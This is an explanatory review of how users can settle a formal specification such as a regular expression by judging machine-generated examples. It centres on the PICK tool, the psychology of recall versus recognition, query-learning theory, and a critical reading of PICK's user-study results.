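# Finding out what a user wants specified by having them judge generated examples

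## Turning a request into a formal specification by judging examples

A specification states precisely which inputs, outputs or behaviours are acceptable. People write specifications in formal languages, whose meaning is exact enough for a machine to check. Examples are regular expressions for the shape of a piece of text, temporal logic for the order of events, and SQL for questions to a database. These languages take time to learn, but language models can now write specifications in them from a sentence of ordinary English. A person still has to check the result, and someone who could not have written a formula often cannot tell by reading it whether it is the right one.

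Some systems show users concrete cases so that they don't have to read a formal specification. The model writes several formal versions of the request, and a program looks for a case that the versions treat differently. The user then says what should happen in that case, and the answer counts against every version that disagrees with it.

Pierce (2026), in *Properties for the People*, pictures a specification as a region within the universe of all conceivable behaviours, containing those that are allowed. A user's intent is a similar region, containing everything the user would accept if asked about every case, so far as the user has decided. The user puts this intent into words, and the formal specification is written from those words. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) distinguishes intent, words and formal text, and argues that the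 formal text will tend to allow more than the user wants because some of the intent is never put into words.

A candidate is one formal version of the request, usually written by a model. An example is one case that the system shows the user, such as a string or a small database. A judgment is the user's answer about an example, which can be accept, reject, unsure, or a choice among several outputs. An example is distinguishing if one candidate that hasn't been ruled out accepts it and another rejects it, or if two such candidates give different outputs on it.

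### A date checker that puts the month first

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called PICK and open with a small accident. They asked GPT-5, in September 2025, for a regular expression that checks whether a string of the form dd-mm-yyyy is a valid date. It returned this:

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

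Most characters in a regular expression stand for themselves, so the hyphens match hyphens. Square brackets match one character from a set, so `[1-9]` matches any digit from 1 to 9 and `[12]` matches a 1 or a 2. The vertical bar means "or", round brackets group parts of the pattern, `\d` matches any digit, and `{4}` means four of whatever precedes it. The marks `^` and `$` tie the pattern to the start and end of the string. Without them, many tools look for the pattern anywhere inside a longer text, so the pattern `dog` also matches "shibe doges", an example from slides by Haibel (2015).

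The expression's first group matches 01 to 12 and its second matches 01 to 31, so the month comes first, though the user asked for the day first. The model's output included a warning that the expression checks only structure, not whether a given day exists in a given month. The warning is correct but unrelated to the mistake.

Suppose the user tries the expression on 10-10-2012. The expression accepts it, as it should, but the user learns nothing, because 10 October looks the same whether the day or the month comes first. The same happens with every date whose day is 12 or lower, which is 144 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year. But the user also wants 22-04-2012 accepted, and the expression rejects it because there is no month 22.

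When Prasad and colleagues asked for real date validity as well, they got something much longer, with the day now in first place. It consists of four alternatives with bars between them:

- For the 31st of the long months: `31-(?:0[13578]|1[02])-(?:\d{4})`
- For the 29th and 30th of every month but February: `29|30-(?:0[13-9]|1[0-2])-(?:\d{4})`
- For the 29th of February: `29-02-` and then a group that picks out leap years by their last two digits, with `[048]000` for the centuries
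- For the days from 1 to 28: `0[1-9]|1\d|2[0-8]-` and then any month from 01 to 12 and a four-digit year

`(?:` opens a group, like an ordinary parenthesis, and each of the four alternatives has its own group. The expression's design is sensible. Prasad and colleagues present it as too complex for a developer to inspect, but a patient reader can work through it by hand.

The error is in `29|30-`. In a regular expression, the bar binds more loosely than concatenation, just as plus binds more loosely than times in 2 + 3 × 4. The line therefore means "either 29, or 30 followed by a month and a year" instead of "29 or 30, followed by a month and a year". When matched against whole strings, the expression accepts "29" alone as a date. The correct form is `(?:29|30)-`.

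The last line has the same fault, and there it does more damage. Bare "07" and bare "15" pass, and only the days from 20 to 28 ever get as far as a month and a year. So the expression rejects 10-10-2012 and 15-06-2020. It rejects 29-04-2012 too, and also 29-02-2000, a real leap day, because the only century years it allows for are 0000, 4000 and 8000. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year it accepts 126. (All this holds for whole strings. The expression has no closing `$`, so a tool that is content with a match at the start of the string would accept 10-10-2012 on the strength of its first two characters, and "10 green bottles" as well.)

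Whether an example distinguishes between candidates depends on which candidates are being compared. The string 10-10-2012 could not show that the month-first expression was wrong, but it does distinguish that expression from the long one, because only one of them accepts it.

### Three sources of a wrong specification

In the date case, the model made a mistake, because the request said dd-mm-yyyy, which clearly puts the day first. Mistakes like this are still common in harder notations. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had four recent models write specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language whose statements and proofs a computer can check. With one attempt per task, the models got between 59.3 and 63.5 per cent right. The scoring is strict, since a specification counts as a failure if it does not compile or if the automatic checker cannot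 decide it. Even so, 53 of GPT-5.6's specifications compiled and then failed, and a user could not detect those failures by compiling. Some failures are due to task descriptions that leave edge cases open, rather than to the models' mistakes.

A request can be ambiguous even when the user knows what they want. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. Model-written code typically does the first, even if the user wanted the second. Showing the user this list with both possible outputs would settle the question.

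Sometimes the user has not decided exactly what they want. Prasad and colleagues imagine a request for a regular expression that matches the countries of North America. No canonical list exists, and the user may never have considered whether to include some or all of the Caribbean. In that case, the user forms part of their intent while judging the examples, rather than reporting an intent they already had.

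The distinction affects how long it will be worth having users judge examples. Better models will make fewer mistakes like the month-first one. But Prasad and colleagues argue that this will only shift the user's effort from rejecting plainly wrong candidates to settling edge cases and conventions, because a prompt as short as "Regex for dates" leaves the order, the permitted formats and the calendar open however good the model is. They haven't measured this shift, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong about requests that really are ambiguous.

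### The loop

Systems that work by judging examples differ in their formal language and in their rules for counting answers. Most of them follow roughly this course:

1. The user describes in ordinary words what they want.
2. A model returns several candidates. (One can also ask several models, or alter a candidate mechanically.)
3. The system sets aside candidates that mean the same thing. `[0-9]{2}` and `[0-9][0-9]` look different and accept exactly the same strings, so no example could ever separate them.
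4. The system finds a distinguishing example for the candidates that remain.
5. The user judges it.
6. The system checks the judgment against every candidate and drops those that conflict with it, at once or after repeated conflicts.
7. If several candidates remain, the system goes back to step 4. It stops when one is left, or none.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) shows why step 2 needs several candidates. It prints five model-written versions of one English statement about adding an item to a list. One of the five is equivalent to the correct version, but the system cannot directly check which candidate matches the English.

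Steps 3 and 4 are one computation. Write $L(A)$ for the set of strings that candidate $A$ accepts. The examples that distinguish $A$ from $B$ are

$$(L(A) \setminus L(B)) \cup (L(B) \setminus L(A)),$$

the strings that exactly one of them accepts. If this set is empty, the candidates are equivalent. If not, any member will serve as a question. For regular expressions a computer can always work the set out, because their languages are closed under negation and intersection: "accepted by $A$ and not by $B$" is again something a regular expression can describe. SQL offers no such general guarantee, and systems for it have to settle for less.

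If the user judges without error and one conflict rules out a candidate, every clear answer removes at least one candidate. Narrowing $n$ candidates to one therefore takes at most $n-1$ clear answers, and about $\log_2 n$ when each example splits the remaining candidates in half.

To try this on the date expressions, suppose the model had also offered a day-first version of its short expression, `^(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(\d{4})$`, and that one conflict is enough to remove a candidate.

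| Example | Month-first | Long | Day-first | User's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-04-2012 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accept |
| 10-10-2012 | accepts | rejects | accepts | accept |
| 31-02-2012 | rejects | rejects | accepts | reject |

The user accepts 22-04-2012, which eliminates the month-first expression, and then accepts 10-10-2012, which eliminates the long one. The loop stops with only the day-first expression left, although that expression would accept the 31st of February, a date this user never saw. If the loop starts with 31-02-2012 instead, the user rejects it, which eliminates the day-first expression, and then accepts 22-04-2012, which eliminates the month-first one. That leaves the long expression, with its bare "29". The two orders produce different specifications, both wrong, even though the user answered truthfully each time.

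This can happen only because none of the three candidates is right. When the right specification is among the candidates, truthful judgments never remove it, whatever their order, and the loop ends with it. Otherwise, a lone survivor is only a candidate that no judged example has ruled out yet. Ending with no candidate is often better, because the user then knows that something went wrong. The first run would have ended that way if it had continued to 31-02-2012. PICK makes accidents less likely by requiring more than one conflict before it drops a candidate and some positive support before it settles on one.

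An example that separates candidates well can also be unhelpful to the person judging it. Prasad and colleagues point out that 10-10-2012 may separate two candidates very well but give little indication of whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also includes examples that the language model suggests, such as 22-04-2012, which may separate fewer candidates but make the order of day and month obvious.

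### Other ways to settle what the user meant

The simplest alternative to judging examples is to read the candidate specifications and choose one. Prasad and colleagues expect little from this, because people who face a long formal text get tired, trust the machine, want to finish, and approve it. Trained reviewers can also miss flaws. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because nothing in it requires the result to include the common elements. The gap is hard to miss when someone is shown the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3] with an empty result and asked whether that is acceptable.

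The user can also write the examples. In programming by example, a person supplies a few inputs with the outputs they want, and a program called a synthesiser searches for a rule that fits them all. Prasad and colleagues discuss it alongside an older tradition, dating from the 1960s and the work of Green, Waldinger and Lee, in which the user supplied a specification and the machine derived the program from it. Researchers later built example-driven tools for many notations, including REGAE for regular expressions and LtlTalk for temporal logic. A language model can make the search unnecessary. In *ScatterShot* (2023), the user shows a model that "Christmas" should become "12/25", the model converts other dates in the same way, and the tool steers the user towards the further examples most worth labelling. The weakness of programming by example is that somebody has to think of the revealing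 examples. A user who does not know how loosely the bar binds has no reason to try "29". Prasad and colleagues also note that a user would have to list every country in North America to specify that set to a synthesiser with no knowledge of the world. Whether judging examples is easier than inventing them is a question for psychology as much as for computing.

A model can also do the checking instead of the user. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), a model writes cases that a specification should allow and cases it should forbid. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) has a model judge whether a specification wrongly allows a forbidden case. The model must try to prove this formally only when it judges that the specification does, so the procedure doesn't catch errors the model misses.

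Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also report discouraging results in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They had models write specifications from a written requirement and a C program that might be faulty. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. A specification faithful to the requirement should expose a wrong program, but some of the models' specifications were too weak or copied the program's mistake, so they let wrong programs pass. More elaborate procedures, including one in which a model reviewed each draft, did not fully fix this.

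A second model may well detect that the month comes first where the user asked for the day, and this check requires no effort from the user. But it cannot determine which of Lahiri's two lists the user had in mind, because the request does not contain that information. The user may not have decided yet about the Caribbean, and only the user can make that decision.

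## Why judging an example can be easier than writing a specification

Prasad and colleagues have users of their tool, PICK, judge examples partly because they hold that recognising is generally easier than generating. They say this when comparing PICK with tools whose users must invent examples, and the one source they cite for it is the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1983 book *Elements of Episodic Memory*.

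Tulving's book is about memory, but PICK users don't have to remember anything. The argument that judging is easier also draws on research about comparing things side by side, and on a common belief in computing that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. People often treat these claims as one, but each has its own evidence, some of which counts against it.

### Recalling a word and recognising it

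In a typical memory experiment, people study a list of words and take a test later. In a recall test, they produce the words themselves, sometimes with a cue such as a related word. In a recognition test, they see the studied words mixed with new ones and pick out those they studied. People usually do better at recognition.

One explanation is that recall takes two steps: thinking of words that might have been on the list, and deciding which of them were. Recognition takes only the second step, because the experimenter supplies the words. If this is right, anyone who can recall a word should also be able to recognise it. PICK divides the work similarly, since the model generates the possibilities and the user judges them.

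Tulving himself did a lot to undermine this explanation. In 1973 he and Donald Thomson published an experiment that made people carry out the two steps separately. *Encoding specificity revisited* (reposted in 2012), a later paper that used almost the same procedure, describes it:

1. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and the experimenters told them that the other word might help them later.
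2. They saw a new cue, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Often "water" was one of them.
3. They circled any of their own words that they remembered studying.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that went with it.

People circled only 24 per cent of the studied words they had just written down, but recalled 63 per cent when given the original cues. The first figure counts only the words people had managed to generate, so the two percentages have slightly different bases. Even so, on the two-step account, people shouldn't be able to recall a word they can't recognise. Many people who failed to recognise "water" in their own handwriting could produce it a few minutes later.

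Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words. Tulving and Thomson explained it by context. Next to "whisky", water is something to drink, but after "lake" it is something to swim in. Thomson and Tulving (1970) had already argued, from three experiments in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, that how well a cue works depends on how well it fits the way the person took in the word at study, however strongly the cue and word are otherwise associated.

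The later paper tested this by varying how well the two contexts matched. In its first experiment, with 60 participants, people recognised 53 per cent of the words they had generated when both cues were opposites of the word (groom–WOMAN, then "man"). They recognised 27 per cent when they had studied the word beside an unrelated one (floor–WOMAN) and then generated it from a near-synonym. Context therefore had a large effect on recognition, but it wasn't the only factor, because one mismatched combination did as well as a matched one, contrary to the prediction.

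By 1983 Tulving had broadened the idea into a general theory that people recollect an event only if what they stored is similar enough to what the test gives them. In this theory, recognition is usually easier than recall only because a copy of the word is usually a very good cue. The book that Prasad and colleagues cite for the general rule also contains this theory, which is the best-known reason to qualify the rule.

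Another experiment comes closer to what a PICK user does, because it had no study list. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, gave 54 students a page of 32 surnames and asked them to circle those of real people who were famous before 1950. Half of the names qualified. The students then saw first names with short descriptions and filled in the surnames. Of the surnames they filled in correctly, they had failed to circle 53.4 per cent. Muter had chosen surnames that took up at least half a column of the Toronto telephone directory, and such a common surname, shown alone, may well not bring its one famous bearer to mind.

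People judging an example can also fail to think of something relevant that they know. Suppose an administrator sees a teaching assistant's request to grade an assignment. They may approve it without thinking that the assistant could also be a student on the course, even though they know this and would have said so if asked.

Otherwise the two tasks are quite different. A user judging dates hasn't first studied a list of valid ones. They reject 31-04-2024 because April has 30 days, and if they accept it by mistake, it's because they didn't know this or didn't look closely, not because they forgot a particular occasion. The experimenter in a memory study also has the correct list and can count mistakes, as Muter did when his students circled 9 per cent of the lures. PICK has no such list, because the user's answer is the standard. So the memory research supports PICK only by a fairly loose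 analogy.

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on memory research, is that judging an example takes only the knowledge relevant to that example. Judging 31-04-2024 requires knowing only the length of April, whereas writing the regular expression requires knowing the length of every month, the rule for leap years, and that the alternation bar (|) has low precedence. Judging doesn't help when the user is wrong about something the example depends on. A user who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year will accept 29-02-2100, which doesn't exist, and would make the same mistake when writing the expression.

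### Two examples side by side

PICK shows its examples in pairs whenever it can. Prasad and colleagues trace this to James and Eleanor Gibson's 1955 theory of perceptual learning. Perceptual learning means getting better, with experience, at telling similar things apart. The Gibsons argued that people improve by coming to notice differences that were there all along, rather than by adding associations to what they perceive. At a wine tasting, for example, a person who could say little about one glass can often say how it differs from the next.

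Education researchers have since developed the idea using what they call contrasting cases, which are examples chosen to be alike except in the feature a learner should notice. In a related approach, variation theory, teachers also show several examples at once and vary a feature of interest between them. Researchers in both traditions recommend showing things that fall under a concept together with things that don't.

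With the date checker, for example, a user who sees only 04-22-2012 may accept it because it looks like an ordinary date, especially if they live in the United States. If they see it next to 22-04-2012, they can easily see that the two strings differ only in the order of day and month, and that this order is what they have to decide. The comparison doesn't tell them which order is right, though. Someone who has never heard of the leap-year rule for century years could compare 29-02-2000 and 29-02-2100 for a long time without seeing why anyone would treat them differently.

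PICK doesn't guarantee pairs as closely matched as this. When two candidates each accept strings that the other rejects, it takes one string from each side of the disagreement. For the day-first and month-first expressions, that could produce 22-04-2012 and 04-22-2012, but it could equally produce 22-04-2012 and 03-31-1987, which differ in nearly everything. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their pairs don't fully fit the theory. REGAE, the older tool for regular expressions, can make a new example by altering a string the user has already seen. That should give closer pairs, though the user has to ask for them.

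PICK also has a mode that highlights the characters in which two strings differ, and it keeps all earlier judgments on the screen so that an odd one stands out. Participants in its experiments went back and changed a few of their answers. It is still unknown whether the pairs themselves help, because none of the experiments compared them with single examples. Most research on contrasting cases also studies how students learn a concept, whereas a person who wants a date checker may only need to notice one thing once.

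### Asking about one string and asking about the whole specification

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe what a user's judgments can achieve. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a set of strings by asking a teacher who knows the set two kinds of question. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether a particular string is in the set. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a specification of the whole set is right, and if it isn't, the teacher has to supply a string that the specification classifies wrongly. With both kinds of question, L* can learn any set that a regular expression can describe, and the work grows only moderately with the complexity of the set.

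PICK's users answer membership queries. To answer an equivalence query, they would have to confirm that a regular expression is correct, which PICK was built to spare them.

Answers to membership queries can never add up to an answer to an equivalence query if every regular expression is still possible. Suppose the user has judged a finite set of strings $S$, and a specification that accepts the set $L$ agrees with every judgment. Take any string $t$ that the user hasn't judged, and change the specification's verdict on $t$ alone:

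$$L' = \begin{cases} L \setminus \{t\} & \text{if } t \in L \\ L \cup \{t\} & \text{if } t \notin L \end{cases}$$

If a regular expression can describe $L$, one can also describe $L'$, and $L'$ agrees with every judgment too. However many judgments the user has made, they can't determine which of these two different specifications the user wants.

Practical users may not mind an error on a single string, so they could settle for a specification that is probably almost right. Checking for that still takes many judgements if the examples are chosen at random. Suppose a specification is wrong on 1 per cent of the strings it will be used on. A user who judges $m$ of those strings, drawn at random, will see no error with probability $0.99^m$, which falls below 5 per cent only when $m$ reaches 299. Few people would correctly judge 299 strings to check one regular expression.

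If the right specification is one of four candidates, the user only has to exclude the other three rather than every conceivable $L'$, and three well-chosen examples are enough if the answers are reliable. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, arranges such problems by how much the learner knows at the start. At the easy end, the learner has the grammar, meaning the rules that define the set, and only has to test strings against it. In the middle, the learner has several candidate grammars and must find the right one. At the hard end, the learner has only examples. By turning the request into a few candidates, the language model moves the problem most of the way towards the easy end.

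It can also matter whether the user can reject examples. Peyrichou cites a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 about learners who see only strings that belong to the set they are trying to learn. If the possible answers include every finite set and at least one infinite set, no method is guaranteed to settle on the right one. When a learner settles on the infinite set, it has seen only finitely many strings, and the true set might contain only those. In that case, no string from the true set will ever contradict the guess. Similarly, the pattern `.*`, which accepts any line of text, fits every list of strings that a user might want accepted, but a single rejection rules it out.

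Even with rejections, learning from examples isn't easy. Finding the smallest automaton (the kind of machine that carries out a regular expression) that fits a given set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But checking four existing candidates against a judged string takes a computer almost no time.

### Recognising is not always the cheaper direction

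Checking doesn't always take less work than finding, even for machines. Peyrichou's survey has no experiments of its own, but most of the results it collects are well established. For regular languages, the sets of strings that regular expressions describe, producing a string of length $n$ and testing one both take time proportional to $n$. Testing takes longer than producing for context-free grammars, which can also describe nested structures such as matched brackets. A program can produce some string in $n$ to $n^2$ steps, while testing a given string takes about $n^3$ steps by the textbook method and roughly $n^{2.37}$ by the fastest known one.

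Peyrichou reports a far larger gap for context-sensitive grammars, whose rules can depend on neighbouring symbols. Testing a string is extremely hard in the worst case, while the survey gives the complexity of producing one as only $n^3$. The $n^3$ figure is doubtful because it assumes that a string of length $n$ never takes more than $n$ steps to build. Context-sensitive rules can replace one symbol with another many times without lengthening the string.

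Producing a string becomes harder than testing one when the string has to meet a further requirement. For a program, building a sentence that uses exactly the words in a given collection can be NP-complete, while testing a finished sentence against the grammar stays manageable. Peyrichou explains that a tester has to take the string it is given, while a producer can choose an easy one unless something constrains the choice.

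A user writing a specification can easily write almost any regular expression, but only a few are right. The intuition behind PICK is probably strongest here. But not every example is easy for a person to judge. If a query returns the average of a column with ten thousand rows, the user can't tell whether the number is right without recalculating it.

### What writing can do that judging cannot

Someone writing a specification can cover cases that nobody has shown them. The day-first expression left after one run of the loop accepts seven dates that don't exist in an ordinary year, including the 31st of February. A user can rule out all seven by writing "reject days that don't exist", but would need seven separate judgments to do so by example. Searching for examples on which the candidates differ also won't reveal an error they all share.

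For this reason, PICK also lets users do some writing. They can add their own examples and edit the ones they see, and Prasad and colleagues report that seeing a machine-made string sometimes leads a user to change it into a more interesting one. Users can also rewrite the request, and PICK then applies their earlier judgments to the new candidates.

People may also remember a specification better if they wrote it. In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described the generation effect, in which people remember words they produced better than words they only read. A developer who worked out why February needs its own branch may still know the reason a year later, when the expression has to change, while someone who accepted five strings and rejected three may not. This is again an analogy from research on word lists, and the PICK experiments measured whether people ended up with the right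 expression, not what they remembered of it.

### When judging wins

Judging examples is likely to beat writing a specification under four conditions:

1. **The user has a stable standard.** The calendar provides one for dates. A user who is still making up their mind about the Caribbean may give answers that no single rule fits, and people sometimes change their standard because of the examples they see.
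2. **The example is small enough to assess.** Fortunately, examples needn't grow with the specification. A request for access names one person, one action and one resource however long the policy is, and Prasad and colleagues found that traces of two or three states can separate quite large temporal formulas. Database queries are harder, because their answers can be long tables, or single numbers that are hard to check.
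3. **The examples fall where the candidates differ.** Otherwise the user can answer every question correctly and be no closer to a choice. This is the system's job, and for regular expressions a computer can do it reliably.
4. **The right candidate is in the set.** This depends on the model, which may be good at judging a specification when it sees one and still fail to list the one the user needs. The user has no direct way to check, but their judgments may reveal that the right candidate is missing: one judgment can count against some of the candidates and another against the rest, until none is left. This isn't guaranteed, because the loop may also stop while one wrong candidate survives.

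## Regular expressions and access rules: the PICK experiments

PICK stands for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout. Prasad and colleagues built it for regular expressions, access rules and temporal logic, and published the regular-expression version as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. All three versions find examples and count votes the same way.

### From a request to a pair of examples

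Prasad and colleagues suggest about four candidates for each request, because people get bored or overwhelmed by many more. The candidates can come from a model or, sometimes, from research on the mistakes people make in the language, which provides wrong versions that somebody might really have written.

When several candidates mean the same thing, PICK treats them as one but keeps every version, so the user can choose the most readable at the end.

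PICK draws its examples from the strings that one candidate, $A$, accepts and another, $B$, rejects, or vice versa. Finding these strings requires negation and intersection, so PICK suits only formal languages in which a computer can do both and can tell whether the result is empty.

For regular expressions, a computer can do all of this with automata. An automaton reads a string one character at a time and ends in a state that either accepts or rejects it. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of $B$'s automaton gives one that accepts exactly what $B$ rejects. This requires a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each character, but every regular expression has one. The computer then runs the swapped automaton alongside $A$'s on the same input and looks for a path that ends with both accepting. The characters along that path form a string that $A$ accepts and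 $B$ rejects. The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs of states to visit. If the computer finds no such string, and none that $B$ accepts and $A$ rejects, the two candidates are equivalent.

If $B$ accepts every string that $A$ does and more, PICK can't pair a string that only $A$ accepts with one that only $B$ accepts. Instead, it can show one string that both accept and one that only $B$ accepts. With more than two candidates, it looks for examples that divide the whole set. It searches for only about a second and then uses the best examples it has found, because Prasad and colleagues would rather avoid making the user wait than find the perfect question.

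### Counting the votes

PICK checks each judgment against every candidate, not only the two that produced the example:

| User's judgment | Candidate accepts the example | Candidate rejects the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | one upvote | one downvote |
| Reject | one downvote | no change |
| Unsure | no change | no change |

PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes. It returns the last remaining candidate only if that candidate has at least one upvote. Users can change both thresholds.

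A candidate gets no upvote for agreeing with a rejection. Otherwise it could win without the user having approved anything it accepts. For example, an expression that accepts no strings agrees with every rejection.

In early pilot rounds, Prasad and colleagues removed a candidate after one downvote, and many participants eliminated every candidate. When the researchers raised the threshold to two, the share of participants who did so fell by 27 per cent on average, and by 4 to 52 per cent depending on the problem. Each pilot round had only ten people, and the researchers also revised the instructions and software between rounds, so the new threshold may not account for the whole drop.

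Sometimes two expressions differ on too few examples to allow two downvotes. For instance, `a*` accepts any number of a's, including none, while `a+` requires at least one, so they differ only on the empty string. In such cases PICK lowers the threshold to the number of distinguishing examples that exist.

If only one candidate is left and it doesn't have enough upvotes, PICK keeps showing examples, where possible one that the candidate accepts and one that it rejects. If no candidate is left, the user can review their earlier answers and change one, or rewrite the request. After a rewrite, PICK sends the old judgments to the model along with the new wording and applies them to the new candidates, so any mistaken judgment the user hasn't noticed carries over too.

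### A run on Unix file paths

Prasad and colleagues give a short example run for the request "Unix filepaths" (the addresses of files on a Unix computer). The model returns four candidates, R1 to R4. Each cell below shows a candidate's upvotes followed by its downvotes after the user's judgment.

| Round | Example | Judgment | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | accept | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
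| 1 | `../a/` | accept | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| 2 | `/a` | accept | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| 2 | `//` | reject | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |

R1 and R4 accept `/a/a`, so they each gain an upvote, while R2 and R3 each get a downvote. R2 and R4 accept `../a/`, a path that starts from the folder above, so R3 gets its second downvote and is eliminated. (The paper's prose lists R2 both among the candidates that accept this string and among those that reject it, but the scores show that R2 accepts it.) In the second round, R2 rejects `/a` and is eliminated too. Only R1 accepts `//`, so when the user rejects that string, R1 gets its second downvote and R4 wins.

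R3's downvotes keep rising after its removal because the user may still change an earlier answer, which could bring R3 back.

With a threshold of one, the first two judgments would have left only R4. But a user who rejected `../a/` by mistake would have removed R4 and ended up with R1. With a threshold of two, R4 remains after that mistake and the run continues.

The last judgment is odd, because Unix systems accept `//` as a path and usually take it to mean the root directory. This user may have wanted a stricter rule than the operating system's, or may not have known that `//` is valid. PICK can't distinguish these cases and treats the answer as correct in both.

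### The regular-expression study

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone had programming experience and had at least seen regular expressions. There were three groups of 50. The control group saw the candidates for each problem and either chose one, said that none was right, or said that they were unsure. The second group judged examples in PICK with the list of candidates on the screen, and the third judged them with the list hidden.

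Every participant worked on the same four problems, each with four candidates:

- **abWords:** strings of a's and b's, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position.
- **Times:** valid 24-hour times with two digits for the hour and two for the minute.
- **Dates:** valid dates in the form mm/dd/yyyy. None of the four candidates was right, and participants didn't know this.
- **VarNames:** names that start with a letter or an underscore and continue with any number of letters, digits or underscores.

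A model supplied the wrong candidates for Times and Dates. The researchers wrote those for abWords and VarNames themselves to capture common mistakes. They also used an earlier version of PICK, which chose examples less efficiently and required four upvotes before settling on a candidate.

The table gives the percentage of each group who got each problem right. The p-values compare each PICK group with the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below .05.

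| Problem | Control | List shown | List hidden | p, shown | p, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22 | 60 | 72 | <.001 | <.001 |
| Times | 62 | 66 | 84 | .835 | .024 |
| Dates | 26 | 70 | 66 | <.001 | <.001 |
| VarNames | 50 | 58 | 58 | .547 | .547 |

Prasad and colleagues write that Times showed no significant difference, but their table marks the comparison with the hidden list as significant. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons. They ran twelve tests in this study, counting those between the two PICK groups, and with that many tests one can easily come out below .05 by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about .004 here. The results for abWords and Dates are well below that threshold, but the result for Times is above it.

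The abWords result shows most clearly how examples help. In the control group, 19 of 50 people chose `((a|b)b)+`, where the plus sign means "one or more times". This puts a b in every even position, but it only accepts strings of even length, so it wrongly rejects "aba". The right candidate was `((a|b)b)+(a|b)?`, which allows one more letter at the end. People reading the two expressions can easily miss this difference, but they are likely to notice it when they use PICK and have to judge "aba".

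PICK made little difference on VarNames, perhaps because of how the two closest candidates differ. The right candidate was `[A-Z_a-z]\w*`, where `\w` stands for a letter, digit or underscore. Its closest rival, `([A-Za-z]|_+[0-9A-Za-z])\w*`, agrees with it on every string except those made up entirely of underscores, so PICK can only separate the two by asking about `_`, `__` and so on. The description allows such names, but they look wrong, and anyone who rejects two of them removes the right candidate. The study materials show that Prasad and colleagues told participants to go by the description and not by intuition, but some may have gone by intuition anyway.

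Experience with regular expressions hardly helped the control group. People who used them regularly got about 44 per cent of the problems right on average, and everyone else about 39 per cent. Prasad and colleagues stress that none of the 13 regular users got both abWords and Dates right, but so few people got either problem right that we would expect fewer than one in 13 to get both.

Showing the list of candidates made no significant difference. In each PICK group, 44 of 50 people thought seeing the list was or would be useful, but the group that couldn't see it did better on abWords and Times and slightly worse on Dates. The production version lets the user choose whether to see it.

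Prasad and colleagues don't report how long participants took, because Prolific can't distinguish time spent working from time away from the task. Control participants could answer with a single choice, while PICK users had to judge at least four examples before the tool would select a candidate. The study therefore doesn't show how much extra time PICK users needed to get their better answers.

### How people came to reject every date

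On Dates, a PICK user was right if they eliminated all four candidates. About two-thirds did, while 26 per cent of the control group correctly said that none was right. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that PICK helps when the model has produced nothing usable. But the pilot rounds showed that people who make mistakes also tend to eliminate every candidate, which on this problem counts as the right answer.

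The four candidates make it possible to work out what different answers would do. The names are descriptive and don't come from the paper.

| Candidate | What it accepts | Where it goes wrong | Chosen by, in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-year | years of only two digits | every string it accepts | 6 |
| Thirty-day | days up to 30, or 28 in February | rejects the 31st of seven months, and 29 February | 7 |
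| Swapped | as thirty-day, plus the 31st of April, June, September and November | as thirty-day, and accepts four days that don't exist | 19 |
| Any-digits | any digits in the right places | accepts 99/99/9999 | 0 |

Suppose a participant makes no mistakes. They reject 04/31/2021 and 06/31/2021, which removes the swapped and any-digits expressions. They accept a few ordinary dates, which removes the short-year expression, since it rejects those dates. The thirty-day expression remains. It accepts only real dates, so the participant will vote against it only if the tool shows them real dates that it rejects, such as 01/31/2021 or 02/29/2020, and two such votes are needed to remove it. If the thirty-day expression gets four upvotes first, the run ends and the study counts the participant as wrong, although all their answers were right.

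Suppose another participant is unsure how long the months are. They accept 04/31/2021, reject 06/31/2021, accept 09/31/2021 and reject 11/31/2021. The two mistaken acceptances remove the short-year and thirty-day expressions, and the two correct rejections remove the other two. No expressions are left after four judgments, and the study counts this participant as right, although half their answers were wrong.

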